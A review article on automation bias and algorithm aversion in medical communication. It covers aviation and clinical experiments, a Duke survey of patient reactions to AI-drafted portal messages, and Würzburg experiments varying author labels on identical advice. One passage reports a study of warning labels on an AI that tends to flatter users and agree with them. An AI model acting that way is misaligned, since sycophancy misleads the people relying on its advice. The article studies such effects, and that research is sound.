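# Automation bias in clinicians and patients: do laypeople trust AI-written medical communication too much or too little?

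## Over-trust and under-trust in automated advice, and how each is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept or prefer a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and so to repeat its errors. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in doctors, nurses and medical students who use computer advice. The question now extends to patients, because large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, draft replies for clinicians to send and answer the medical questions that people type into chatbots at home. Most people who read those answers are laypeople without the medical training to check them. Researchers disagree about whether these readers trust AI too much. A 2025 survey at Duke University suggested the opposite, that patients prefer messages they believe a person wrote. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different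 things under similar names.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias shows up as errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both may come from the same habit. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, borrow an older definition of that habit as the use of the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

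*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that measured how often people missed events an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its incorrect instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. The aid stayed silent on six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

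The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for unaided students, because the aid was right most of the time and prevented more errors than it introduced. To reduce these new errors, Skitka ran a second experiment that tried adding a second crew member, telling students they must check every instruction, and printing the word "Verify" beside each one, but none of these helped. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

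### From the cockpit to the clinic

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, for instance by reading a heart tracing or warning that two drugs interact. The standard survey of automation bias in this setting is *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011, usually cited as 2012), who retrieved 13,821 papers and kept 74. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives a fuller account. It reports that 30 of the 74 studies came from healthcare and 26 from aviation, and that most found people performed better with the software than without it.

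Only four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. Three were of doctors reading heart tracings and one was of nurses checking drug orders. Clinicians made the wrong decision on 231 of 427 occasions when they saw erroneous computer output, and on 172 of 407 when they did not. The pooled risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with the erroneous output (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Goddard called the analysis small and indicative, which seems right for four studies.

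The figures also show that clinicians err about 42% of the time without advice on these deliberately difficult cases, so a raw count of wrong answers after wrong advice would include errors the advice didn't cause. Goddard therefore preferred to count "negative consultations", in which a clinician first gives a right answer, then sees the advice and switches to a wrong one. Four studies reported this measure, at rates from 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, clinicians using the software switched from wrong diagnoses to right ones in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%, a net gain despite the new errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, also uses the measure because it separates automation bias from other errors of thinking.

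Lyell and colleagues later measured omission and commission errors separately in a clinical task. They asked 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs to be prescribed included one that the patient must not have. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios with no alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, they missed the dangerous drug in 78% of scenarios. With these misleading alerts, they also left out the safe drug in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% with no alerts. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and could check them in a drug reference.

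Automation bias also affects qualified specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and erred on 12 of the 40 test images, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The review also raises the concern that fluent, assured text from an LLM could make automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

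The 74 studies link automation bias to inexperience with the task, low confidence in one's own judgement, high trust in the system, heavy workload and shortage of time, though the findings on several of these conflict. A patient reading about a symptom at home would seem to have at least the first two to a high degree. Based on these factors alone, one would expect laypeople to be more prone to automation bias than doctors.

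### Algorithm aversion

But a second body of research finds under-trust. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm that does as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They started from decades of comparisons in which simple statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, and asked why people still choose the expert.

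In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business-school applicants had later done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out, while others saw only their own results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model forecast better than people in all five studies, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

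Under this definition, preferring the human counts as algorithm aversion only if the algorithm is at least as good. This condition matters for medical text because a patient who prefers a doctor's careful letter to a worse one from an AI is judging correctly.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes over-trust and under-trust as opposing phenomena, leading to over-compliance and under-compliance with a machine respectively, but the same group of people can show both. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on a task in which participants identified something, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Switching to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias, which occurred at a rate of 9.0% in the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Refusing a correct recommendation counted as algorithm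 aversion, which was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong recommendations, but no more willing to accept correct ones.

### Four outcomes of advice

A person can follow or reject advice that is either right or wrong, and two of the four possible outcomes are errors. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the terms in the same way.

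Suppose an AI answers 100 medical questions and gets 90 right. A reader who has heard that AI makes things up rejects 20 of the answers at random.

| | Reader follows | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers (90)** | 72 | 18 (under-reliance) |
| **Wrong answers (10)** | 8 (over-reliance) | 2 |

The reader has rejected 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Of the 80 remaining answers, 72 are right, which is 90%, the same proportion as before. Those 20 questions still need answers. If the reader answers them unaided, they must get 18 right to do as well as someone who accepted every answer.

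A second reader might also reject 20 answers but have some ability to tell right from wrong, so that 8 of the 20 are wrong. This reader keeps 78 right answers and only 2 wrong ones. Both readers rejected a fifth of the AI's answers, and they might well score the same on a survey of how far they trust AI. Distinguishing general suspicion from good judgement requires checking which answers each reader rejected.

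Researchers have a way of doing that check. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues in a small online study, in which 46 people decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion, then answered again. Two proportions come out of this:

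- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.

Both measures would be 1 for a perfect judge, and about 0.2 and 0.8 for someone who rejects a random fifth of the suggestions. The two should add up to about 1 for anyone who accepts or rejects suggestions without regard to content, however suspicious they are, and discernment raises the sum above 1. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just thought the same.

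The scheme requires a first, unaided answer, but a patient who opens a message explaining a blood test may have no prior opinion to switch from. Experimenters can instead compare cases with and without advice, as Lyell and colleagues did by giving every student some scenarios with no alerts. This comparison shows only how far the error rate shifted, not which answers the advice changed.

### Ratings, intentions and decisions

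Many studies of laypeople measure only how satisfied readers are with a message or how trustworthy it seems. Others measure whether readers say they would follow the advice. This is closer to behaviour, but readers have nothing at stake when they answer, particularly if the illness is hypothetical. A third kind of study records what people actually decide, such as which diagnosis they settle on or whether they seek care.

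Raees and Papangelis argue against treating trust ratings as a stand-in for appropriate reliance. In the usage they follow, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. A person may depend on a system they think poorly of because they have no alternative, or think highly of a system because it tends to agree with them. Even an honest trust rating is an overall impression, whereas appropriate reliance has to be judged case by case.

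In Skitka's first experiment, an automated aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students who had used it later estimated about 82%. The questionnaire alone would suggest under-trust, yet the same students had followed nearly two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions.

Attitudes toward AI still matter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its mistakes. Participants for whom a correction meant extra work also corrected fewer, an effect unrelated to their opinion of AI.

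### A strict test

A study can show automation bias in the strict sense only if readers know the advice is automated, some of the advice is wrong, and the study also presents the same advice as coming from a human, so that the reactions can be compared.

A reader who accepts a false statement has over-relied on it, but if the first condition is not met, a belief about machines cannot have been the reason. Over-reliance is impossible if the second condition is not met. If every message in an experiment is accurate, a reader who rates those labelled "AI" lower may be showing under-trust, and a reader who likes them is making no mistake.

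The third is needed because wrong information may mislead people whatever its source. Skitka faced a version of this problem. In a follow-up study, 70 students imagined piloting a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. This time the students learned how reliable each source was before choosing. Their choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). They chose the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the earlier flight simulator study had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than weighing and discounting them.

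Most of the clinical evidence meets only the first two conditions. The medical students with prescribing alerts and the doctors who read heart tracings beside a computer's interpretation knew that a machine was advising them, and some of its advice was wrong. But these studies compared the machine's advice with no advice, and a mistaken reading signed by a senior colleague might have done just as much damage. Of the four studies that Goddard pooled, the one on nurses comes closest to a human comparison, because it compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones. The nurses made errors on 38 of 72 occasions with the computer's orders and on 29 of 72 with the handwritten ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

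## The Duke survey that found a reverse bias in patients

In late 2023, researchers at Duke University Health System in North Carolina showed people the same medical message under different author labels, a comparison that most of the clinical studies lack. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) found that patients preferred messages from an LLM, but liked any message slightly less when it was labeled as written with AI's help. They concluded that patients do not have automation bias and may have the opposite, but the first claim is stronger than their data support.

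Clinicians receive so many patient portal messages, sent through a health system's secure website or app, that answering them contributes to burnout. Health systems had begun to use AI drafts, which are replies that an LLM generates for a clinician to check, edit and send. The survey was conducted because there was little research on how patients felt about these drafts.

### Six replies and three labels

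The researchers invited 2,511 members of an unpaid patient advisory committee, almost all of them past or current Duke patients, and 1,455 took part. Each participant received up to three short surveys over three weeks, each about a fictional patient who writes to a "Dr. T". In the least serious case, the patient asks Dr. T to resend a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug. In the next, the patient feels sick after starting an antibiotic. In the most serious, the patient has read a scan report describing a lung mass, probably a hamartoma (a usually benign growth), and asks whether to worry.

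Each question had two replies. Physicians wrote one as they normally answer patients. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, wrote the other, which study physicians checked for accuracy and changed very little. Cavalier and colleagues print all six replies in the paper's supplement, and the medical advice in each pair is nearly identical. Both replies about nausea suggest taking the antibiotic with food, and both replies about the scan say such growths are mostly benign and offer an appointment.

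The replies differ mainly in length and manner. The physician's whole answer to the refill request is "Sure, will send it over now", while ChatGPT's is about 70 words long and includes an apology and praise for the patient's diligence. The other two AI replies are about three times as long as the physicians'.

The researchers then assigned labels at random, so some were true and others false. The human label credited the message entirely to Dr. T, "without the use of text generation software". The AI label credited it to text generation software and added that Dr. T had checked it for accuracy. A third of the messages had no label. Combining three questions, two authors and three label conditions (human, AI or none) made 18 versions.

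The AI label therefore described a doctor-checked draft and did not include the words "artificial intelligence". All six replies ended with Dr. T's signature, whatever the label. Respondents rated unlabelled messages about as highly as those with the human label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, which would be natural with a doctor's name at the bottom.

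### A better text and a worse label

Respondents marked their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that they were satisfied with the interaction, that the information was useful and that they felt cared for. The average differences were:

| Comparison | Satisfied | Useful | Cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text minus physician text | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| AI label minus human label | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
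| AI label minus no label | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction is 0.23 to 0.37 between AI and physician text, and 0.05 to 0.22 between the human and AI labels. Most people were satisfied in every condition. By text, 85% of ratings were positive for AI and 76% for physicians. By label, 78% were positive for AI and 82% for human.

Cavalier and colleagues expected people to mind AI more when the topic was serious, but the label's effect did not differ significantly between a refill and a lung mass, or by who had actually written the message. They acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect such differences.

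If the two effects simply add, an AI message labeled as AI-written still rates higher than a clinician's message labeled as clinician-written. The AI text raises satisfaction by 0.30 and the AI label lowers it by 0.13, which leaves the AI message ahead by about 0.17. The same subtraction gives a lead of about 0.14 for usefulness and 0.24 for feeling cared for.

An undetected interaction would not change this result much. In a design with two authors and two labels, the text effect minus the label effect equals the difference between the two honestly labelled messages, because the scores of the two mislabelled messages cancel. In the Duke survey, the two are only approximately equal, because the text effect also averages in the unlabelled messages.

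Clinicians don't usually say that they wrote a message themselves, so the realistic baseline is a clinician's unlabelled message. Compared with that, a labelled AI draft would score about 0.21 points higher on satisfaction, and an unlabelled AI draft 0.30 points higher. A health system would therefore gain 0.09 points by not disclosing its use of AI. Cavalier and colleagues consider that gain too small to justify nondisclosure and recommend telling patients.

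### How people ranked the wording

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five possible disclosures by how comfortable each made them with Dr. T's use of automated tools. The table shortens their wording.

| Disclosure | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. T wrote it with the support of automated tools | 33% | 18% |
| Text generation software helped create it and Dr. T checked its accuracy | 25% | 27% |
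| Dr. T reviewed and edited it using automated tools, to improve the care experience | 18% | 8% |
| Dr. T reviewed and edited a draft made with automated tools | 15% | 12% |
| Dr. T reviewed and edited it using artificial intelligence, to care more effectively | 9% | 35% |

Cavalier and colleagues note that the most popular wording was also the shortest, and that Duke was adopting it. But it was the only wording that named Dr. T as the writer, so the ranking cannot show whether respondents preferred brevity or human authorship. It is also arguably the least accurate description of a message that an LLM drafts and a doctor checks. The least popular wording was the only one to mention artificial intelligence.

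The second row is the label used in the main experiment. It divided people more than most of the others did, and a different wording might have had a different effect.

### From "reverse bias" to "reverse automation bias"

Cavalier and colleagues write that the results suggest patients "do not experience automation bias". They add that the findings "may demonstrate a reverse bias in medicine", meaning that patients prefer messages they believe come from their clinicians.

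Reports on the study soon simplified this. BlackDoctor's *Do Patients Actually Prefer AI Communications With Their Providers?* dropped the "may" and said the findings "indicate" a reverse bias. EMARKETER's *Consumers like messages from physicians, until they find out AI wrote them* kept the "may" but combined the two ideas, saying the researchers suspected a reverse "automation bias". That phrase suggests the opposite of the error seen in clinicians, but Cavalier and colleagues had described a narrower preference about who writes the messages patients receive.

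A second simplification appeared in HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell*, which reported that the preference for AI messages "reverses" once patients learn that an algorithm wrote them. It doesn't, because the AI message still scored higher than the human one when it was honestly labelled. The mistake is understandable, because the Duke paper's own summary presents the 0.13-point effect of the label as if it were the difference between AI and human authors under disclosure.

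The senior author, Anand Chowdhury, called the results reassuring in Healio's *‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) and argued that disclosure "won't alienate patients".

### Why the survey could not detect over-reliance

A test for automation bias has to include some wrong advice. Most of the clinical experiments did, but every message in the Duke survey was medically sound. If ChatGPT's message to the patient with nausea had recommended doubling the dose, the researchers could have measured how many people accepted the advice and whether the AI label reduced that number.

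The outcome measure is also a problem, because none of the three statements was about whether respondents believed the message or would act on it. A patient can be 0.13 of a point less satisfied with a reply and still follow its advice to take the antibiotic with food.

An experiment outside medicine shows that people can rate an AI lower without being much less influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tends to flatter its users and agree with them. The researchers assigned 2,610 people to see no label, a plain notice that it was an AI, or one of two stronger warnings about flattery. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the AI, how objective they thought it was and their willingness to use it again, but had little effect on how much its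 advice swayed them.

The evidence for a reverse bias is better. Respondents scored the same words lower under the AI label, which is reverse automation bias in the sense of marking advice down because they think a machine produced it. It is less clear that they were wrong to do so. A patient may reasonably be more satisfied when a doctor has taken the time to write the message personally, and satisfaction with an interaction is not a judgement of accuracy. The lower score for usefulness is harder to defend, because the information was the same and the label stated that a doctor had checked it. Even so, a layperson who cannot verify a message has some reason to judge it partly by who wrote it.

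In a more recent review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, naming automation bias as one of the most prominent reasons people accept false health information from AI. They also describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged false tweets to be true more often when GPT-3 had written them than when people had. The experiment directly measured belief in false information, but trust in machines is a poor explanation for the result because participants struggled to tell which tweets came from AI. Both results could hold for the same reader, who might rate a message lower when it is labelled as AI-written but still believe a false, unlabelled AI text.

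Cavalier and colleagues list several limits of their study. The topics were hypothetical, and the survey did not ask people why they preferred one reply or who they thought had written it. The researchers inferred views on disclosure from satisfaction scores instead of asking directly. All respondents came from one health system's panel, and those who answered were older, more educated and more often white and retired than the panel as a whole. Their median age was 57, while the people most familiar with generative AI at the time were younger and more often male.

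The small number of texts is a more serious limit on the main finding. The 0.30-point advantage comes from three pairs of messages, and one pair consists of a six-word reply and a paragraph.

### The same two effects in other experiments

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, separated text from label in the same way, but used far more texts and controlled their length more closely. They took 75 general health questions, such as what to do for burns, and health professionals' answers to them from a public dataset. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions at a similar length, and two researchers checked its answers against the professionals'.

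In an online survey, 142 people each read six answers. Nine in ten of them were under 35. All six answers came from the same source, but three were labeled as coming from human professionals and three as coming from AI. In a separate laboratory study, 40 people each read 12 answers covering every combination of source and label. Nobody was told beforehand that the labels might be false.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran a larger experiment using 65 real questions from a Reddit forum where volunteer physicians give answers. Each of the 1,454 participants imagined being the patient and read one answer, written by either a physician or an early version of ChatGPT. A label, either true or false, identified the writer as a physician or AI.

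All three experiments produced average trust scores on a 5-point scale:

| Text and label | Sun, survey | Sun, laboratory | Ruben |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text, human label | 4.07 | 3.92 | 3.94 |
| AI text, AI label | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.58 |
| Human text, human label | 4.01 | 3.67 | 3.12 |
| Human text, AI label | 3.76 | 3.56 | 2.76 |

AI text labeled as a professional's scored highest every time, and a professional's text labeled as AI scored lowest. The Duke survey, Ruben and colleagues, and the laboratory study all found no interaction between the text's actual source and its label.

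When messages were honestly labelled, readers rated the AI message higher than the human one by 0.46 points in Ruben's experiment and 0.11 in Sun's laboratory, but 0.14 lower in Sun's survey. Most of this variation comes from the text. Averaged over labels, AI text raised ratings by 0.82 points in Ruben's experiment, 0.23 in Sun's laboratory and only 0.08 in Sun's survey, while the AI label lowered them by between 0.13 and 0.36.

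The choice of human text probably explains much of this. Ruben and colleagues warn that anonymous volunteers on Reddit may not write as they would to their own patients, and coders who did not know who had written each answer rated the physicians' answers as much more rushed. Sun's professionals had written finished reference material, and GPT-4 had no advantage in length. So Duke's finding that people still prefer an honestly labelled AI message may hold only where the alternative is a doctor's hurried reply, though that is the situation AI drafts are meant to improve.

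Both studies have weaknesses in how they measured trust. Sun's trust score averages 13 items, and several of them ask whether the text is clear and easy to read, so a well-organised answer gets a higher score for its layout. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered who had supposedly written the answer. This left 978 people who believed a physician had written it and 476 who believed a chatbot had. If the exclusions caused that imbalance, the two groups may differ in more than who they thought wrote the answer.

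Sun and colleagues also tracked eye movements and bodily signals in the laboratory to measure trust without relying on self-report. Participants fixated more often on the body of an answer when its label named AI, which would fit one survey respondent's claim to read such text "more critically". But their heart rhythms suggested lower arousal under the same label, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign of less mental effort. These two interpretations are hard to reconcile. Neither study planted errors in the answers, so neither could test whether closer reading helps people catch them. Ruben and colleagues did not assess accuracy.

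### Newer models and more experienced patients

All these experiments used models from January 2024 or earlier. A Croatian trial with a newer model and real patients found no general preference for AI text. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) gave 129 emergency eye patients two unlabelled explanations of their diagnosis and treatment. One was based on the ophthalmologist's routine discharge note, and GPT-5 generated the other from the same facts. Both followed the same template and had a target length of 130 to 150 words.

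The patients rated the clinician's text as more empathic than GPT-5's (4.30 against 3.97). Ratings of clarity, usefulness, trust and intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly. Forty-seven patients preferred the clinician's text, 43 preferred GPT-5's and 39 had no preference.

This does not mean that newer models write worse. GPT-5 was instructed to write warmly, but it also had to follow a fixed list of headings and omit any closing remark, which ruled out some of the courtesies that filled ChatGPT's replies at Duke. The result suggests that the advantage of AI-written text depends heavily on length and format. It is not evidence about the label effect, because the patients saw no labels. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from 2026, likewise finds that AI replies often score higher for empathy, with exceptions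 such as a Chinese-language study of autism questions in which people found physicians' answers more useful.

Attitudes may also have changed since 2023. Cavalier and colleagues guessed that patients had not yet formed detailed views on where AI belongs, but might do so with experience. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* reports a later survey of 1,185 patients that fits this guess. In that survey, 57% preferred a faster AI reply for logistical matters such as appointments and refills, but 63% would rather wait for a clinician to answer medical questions. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients, nearly all of whom insisted that a clinician review AI drafts. Some wanted clinicians to write the high-stakes messages themselves.

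The later survey's results may differ from Duke's as much because of its method as because of its date. It asked people to choose between speed and a clinician's expertise, which encourages them to distinguish trivial matters from serious ones. Duke's respondents rated one finished message at a time, and an AI label lowered the rating of a reassuring, doctor-signed paragraph about a lung mass no more than it lowered the rating of a note about a refill.

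## The Würzburg experiments on identical advice with different author labels

In two experiments at the University of Würzburg in Germany, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice and changed only its stated author (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2024). Readers who thought an AI had been involved found the advice less reliable and less empathetic and, in the second experiment, were less willing to follow it. The Duke survey did not measure reliability or willingness to follow the advice.

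### One set of replies under three labels

Every participant read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, each with a layperson's question and a reply. The topics were giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. A physician checked the questions, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered them. The answers were reworded and expanded in places, and a physician then checked them for accuracy.

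One group read that the replies came from a licensed doctor, another that they came from an AI-supported chatbot, and the third that a doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's replies. The third description was true of all the replies. Each participant saw only one label, so nobody could compare the labels directly.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, with an average age of 33. They gave ratings on 7-point scales. The second had 1,230 participants who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. It used 5-point scales and added a question about willingness to follow the advice. Reis and colleagues preregistered both experiments, committing to a design and analysis before collecting data.

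They reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The table shows how much lower the ratings were than with the doctor's label, in these units.

| Rating | AI label, first experiment | Doctor-and-AI label, first experiment | Either AI label, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 | 0.29 | at least 0.21 |
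| Empathy | 0.27 | 0.26 | at least 0.21 |
| Comprehensibility | no significant drop | no significant drop | no significant drop |
| Willingness to follow | not measured | not measured | at least 0.31 |

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that a random person who saw the doctor's label would give a higher reliability rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

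The drop in willingness to follow the advice is closer to a real error than the drop in satisfaction in the Duke survey. The advice was sound and identical in every group, so rejecting it because of the label would be under-reliance. But participants only said what they would do while imagining themselves in someone else's place. Like the Duke survey, the experiments included no wrong advice, so they could not test over-reliance.

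### Why a supervising doctor did not help

A doctor's supervision recovered none of the lost trust in Würzburg, where ratings under the doctor-and-AI label were no higher than under the AI label. The Duke label also described a draft checked by a doctor, and it lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points.

Readers may classify any text an AI helped write as AI work. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply but some were labelled as human. The more readers suspected that AI had edited a human-labelled reply, the less empathetic they found it. People also rate doctors who use AI as less competent and less trustworthy, according to *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*.

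A survey of real patients suggests the opposite. For *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* (2026), Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues questioned 123 ear, nose and throat patients at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. On a 6-point scale, the patients' median confidence was 5 for a doctor's recommendations, 2 for an LLM's and 5 for those of a doctor supported by an LLM.

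The difference may depend on who seems to be in charge. The Mainz patients considered a doctor who uses an LLM as support, while the Würzburg label described a chatbot whose work a doctor revises. Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. The Mainz result is also less precise, because a median on a 6-point scale can miss a modest drop. The lower quartile did fall, from 5 for doctors alone to 4 for doctors with an LLM.

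### Equal interest in the AI service

At the end of the second Würzburg experiment, participants could choose to save a fictitious link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Of those who had seen the doctor's label, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the combined label. Neither the AI label nor the combined label differed significantly from the doctor's label.

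A large drop would probably have shown up in a sample of this size. If interest in the service had fallen by the same 0.31 standard deviations as willingness to follow the advice, only about 12% of the AI group would have saved the link. People who rated the advice more highly were more likely to save the link, so the clicks weren't random.

However, people can save a link to a tool out of curiosity, without trusting it or committing to use it. Reis and colleagues conclude only that the public shows some interest in such tools. Among the Mainz patients, about a third had used LLMs to look up the illness that brought them to the clinic, even though the group had low confidence in an LLM's recommendations. A low rating for AI advice is therefore poor evidence that someone will avoid it.

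The label can still change how people use a service. Reis, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, asked 500 people to describe the symptoms of common conditions for either a chatbot or a physician. Those who thought they were writing to a chatbot wrote descriptions that were less useful for judging how urgently the patient needed care. The descriptions averaged about 228 characters for the chatbot and 255 for the physician, according to Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests*.

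The participants described simulated illnesses. Shorter descriptions do not necessarily show distrust, because people may assume that a machine needs less detail. Whatever the reason, an AI that receives less information is likely to give worse advice. Bartsch reports for the University of Würzburg that the researchers want chatbots to show users examples of good descriptions and ask for missing details.

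### Explanations for the label effect

Reis and colleagues suggest that people may find AI advice dehumanising, or may believe that AI overlooks their individual characteristics, which psychologists call "uniqueness neglect". Their experiments did not test either explanation.

The lower empathy scores fit the idea that AI seems dehumanising. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants, that also fit this idea. People found identical AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. But those studies were about emotional support, where much of what people want is the feeling behind the words. Medical advice also has to be correct, and in Würzburg the reliability ratings fell as much as the empathy ratings. A general dislike of the AI label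 could have lowered both, but it should also have lowered the comprehensibility ratings, which did not fall.

The evidence for uniqueness neglect is mixed. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people preferred human providers and said AI was less able to account for their unique characteristics. If this belief drives the label effect, promising personalised advice should reduce it. Robertson and colleagues tested such promises in early 2021 with 2,675 Americans, who imagined having possible leukaemia or sleep apnoea and chose between a specialist doctor and an AI clinic. In results weighted to represent the US population, 52.9% chose the doctor.

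Some participants read that the AI would use 36 personal measurements to produce a treatment plan "just for you". This had no significant effect on their choice of clinic. Others read that a trained counsellor at the AI clinic would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle, values and goals. This multiplied the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 1.27, enough to raise a 50% share to about 56%. The counsellor was a person, so participants may have wanted human contact as much as attention to their individuality.

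Another possibility is that readers use the label to judge what they can't check for themselves, as Duke's respondents may have done. That would explain why comprehensibility ratings did not fall, since readers can tell for themselves whether a reply is easy to understand. Sun and colleagues similarly describe labels as cues that prompt mental shortcuts when readers are uncertain. The experiment with Reddit questions by Ruben and colleagues also fits this account, because believing that a physician had written an answer raised trust in it about twice as much as it raised its rated quality.

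In Robertson's experiment, a doctor's statement that studies had proven the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, more than any other message. But in preparatory interviews with 24 patients, most still chose a cancer specialist over an AI laboratory after hearing that the laboratory was more accurate. Expectations about accuracy therefore seem to explain only part of the preference for doctors.

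### The strongest distrust in psychiatry

If people object to AI because it lacks human feeling, they should object most where treatment depends on a personal relationship. Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, compared psychiatry with cardiology, orthopaedics and dermatology. In 2022, they asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine seeking help for an unexplained condition. Each read 12 vignettes, which covered a doctor, a doctor with an AI system and a chatbot alone in each specialty.

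Participants distrusted the doctor least, the doctor with AI more and the chatbot most. Distrust of all three was higher in psychiatry than in the other specialties, and the gap was widest for the doctor with AI. Willingness to follow treatment and to disclose health information showed largely the reverse pattern.

Riedl and colleagues suggest that people picture a psychiatrist's attention shifting from the patient to the computer. That would support the dehumanising explanation, but privacy may also play a part. When the doctor used AI, but not otherwise, participants feared a loss of privacy more in psychiatry than in cardiology or orthopaedics. Specialty accounted for about 4% of the variation in distrust, compared with 40% for the provider.

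In the first Würzburg experiment, by contrast, the author label accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliability ratings. This percentage is not strictly comparable with Riedl's, because Riedl's participants rated every combination and the analysis removed stable differences between people. Riedl's participants also saw all three providers, which encouraged them to compare. The label probably also mattered less in the Würzburg experiment because participants could judge a sensible piece of advice partly on its content, whereas Riedl's questions were about relying on a provider's decisions.

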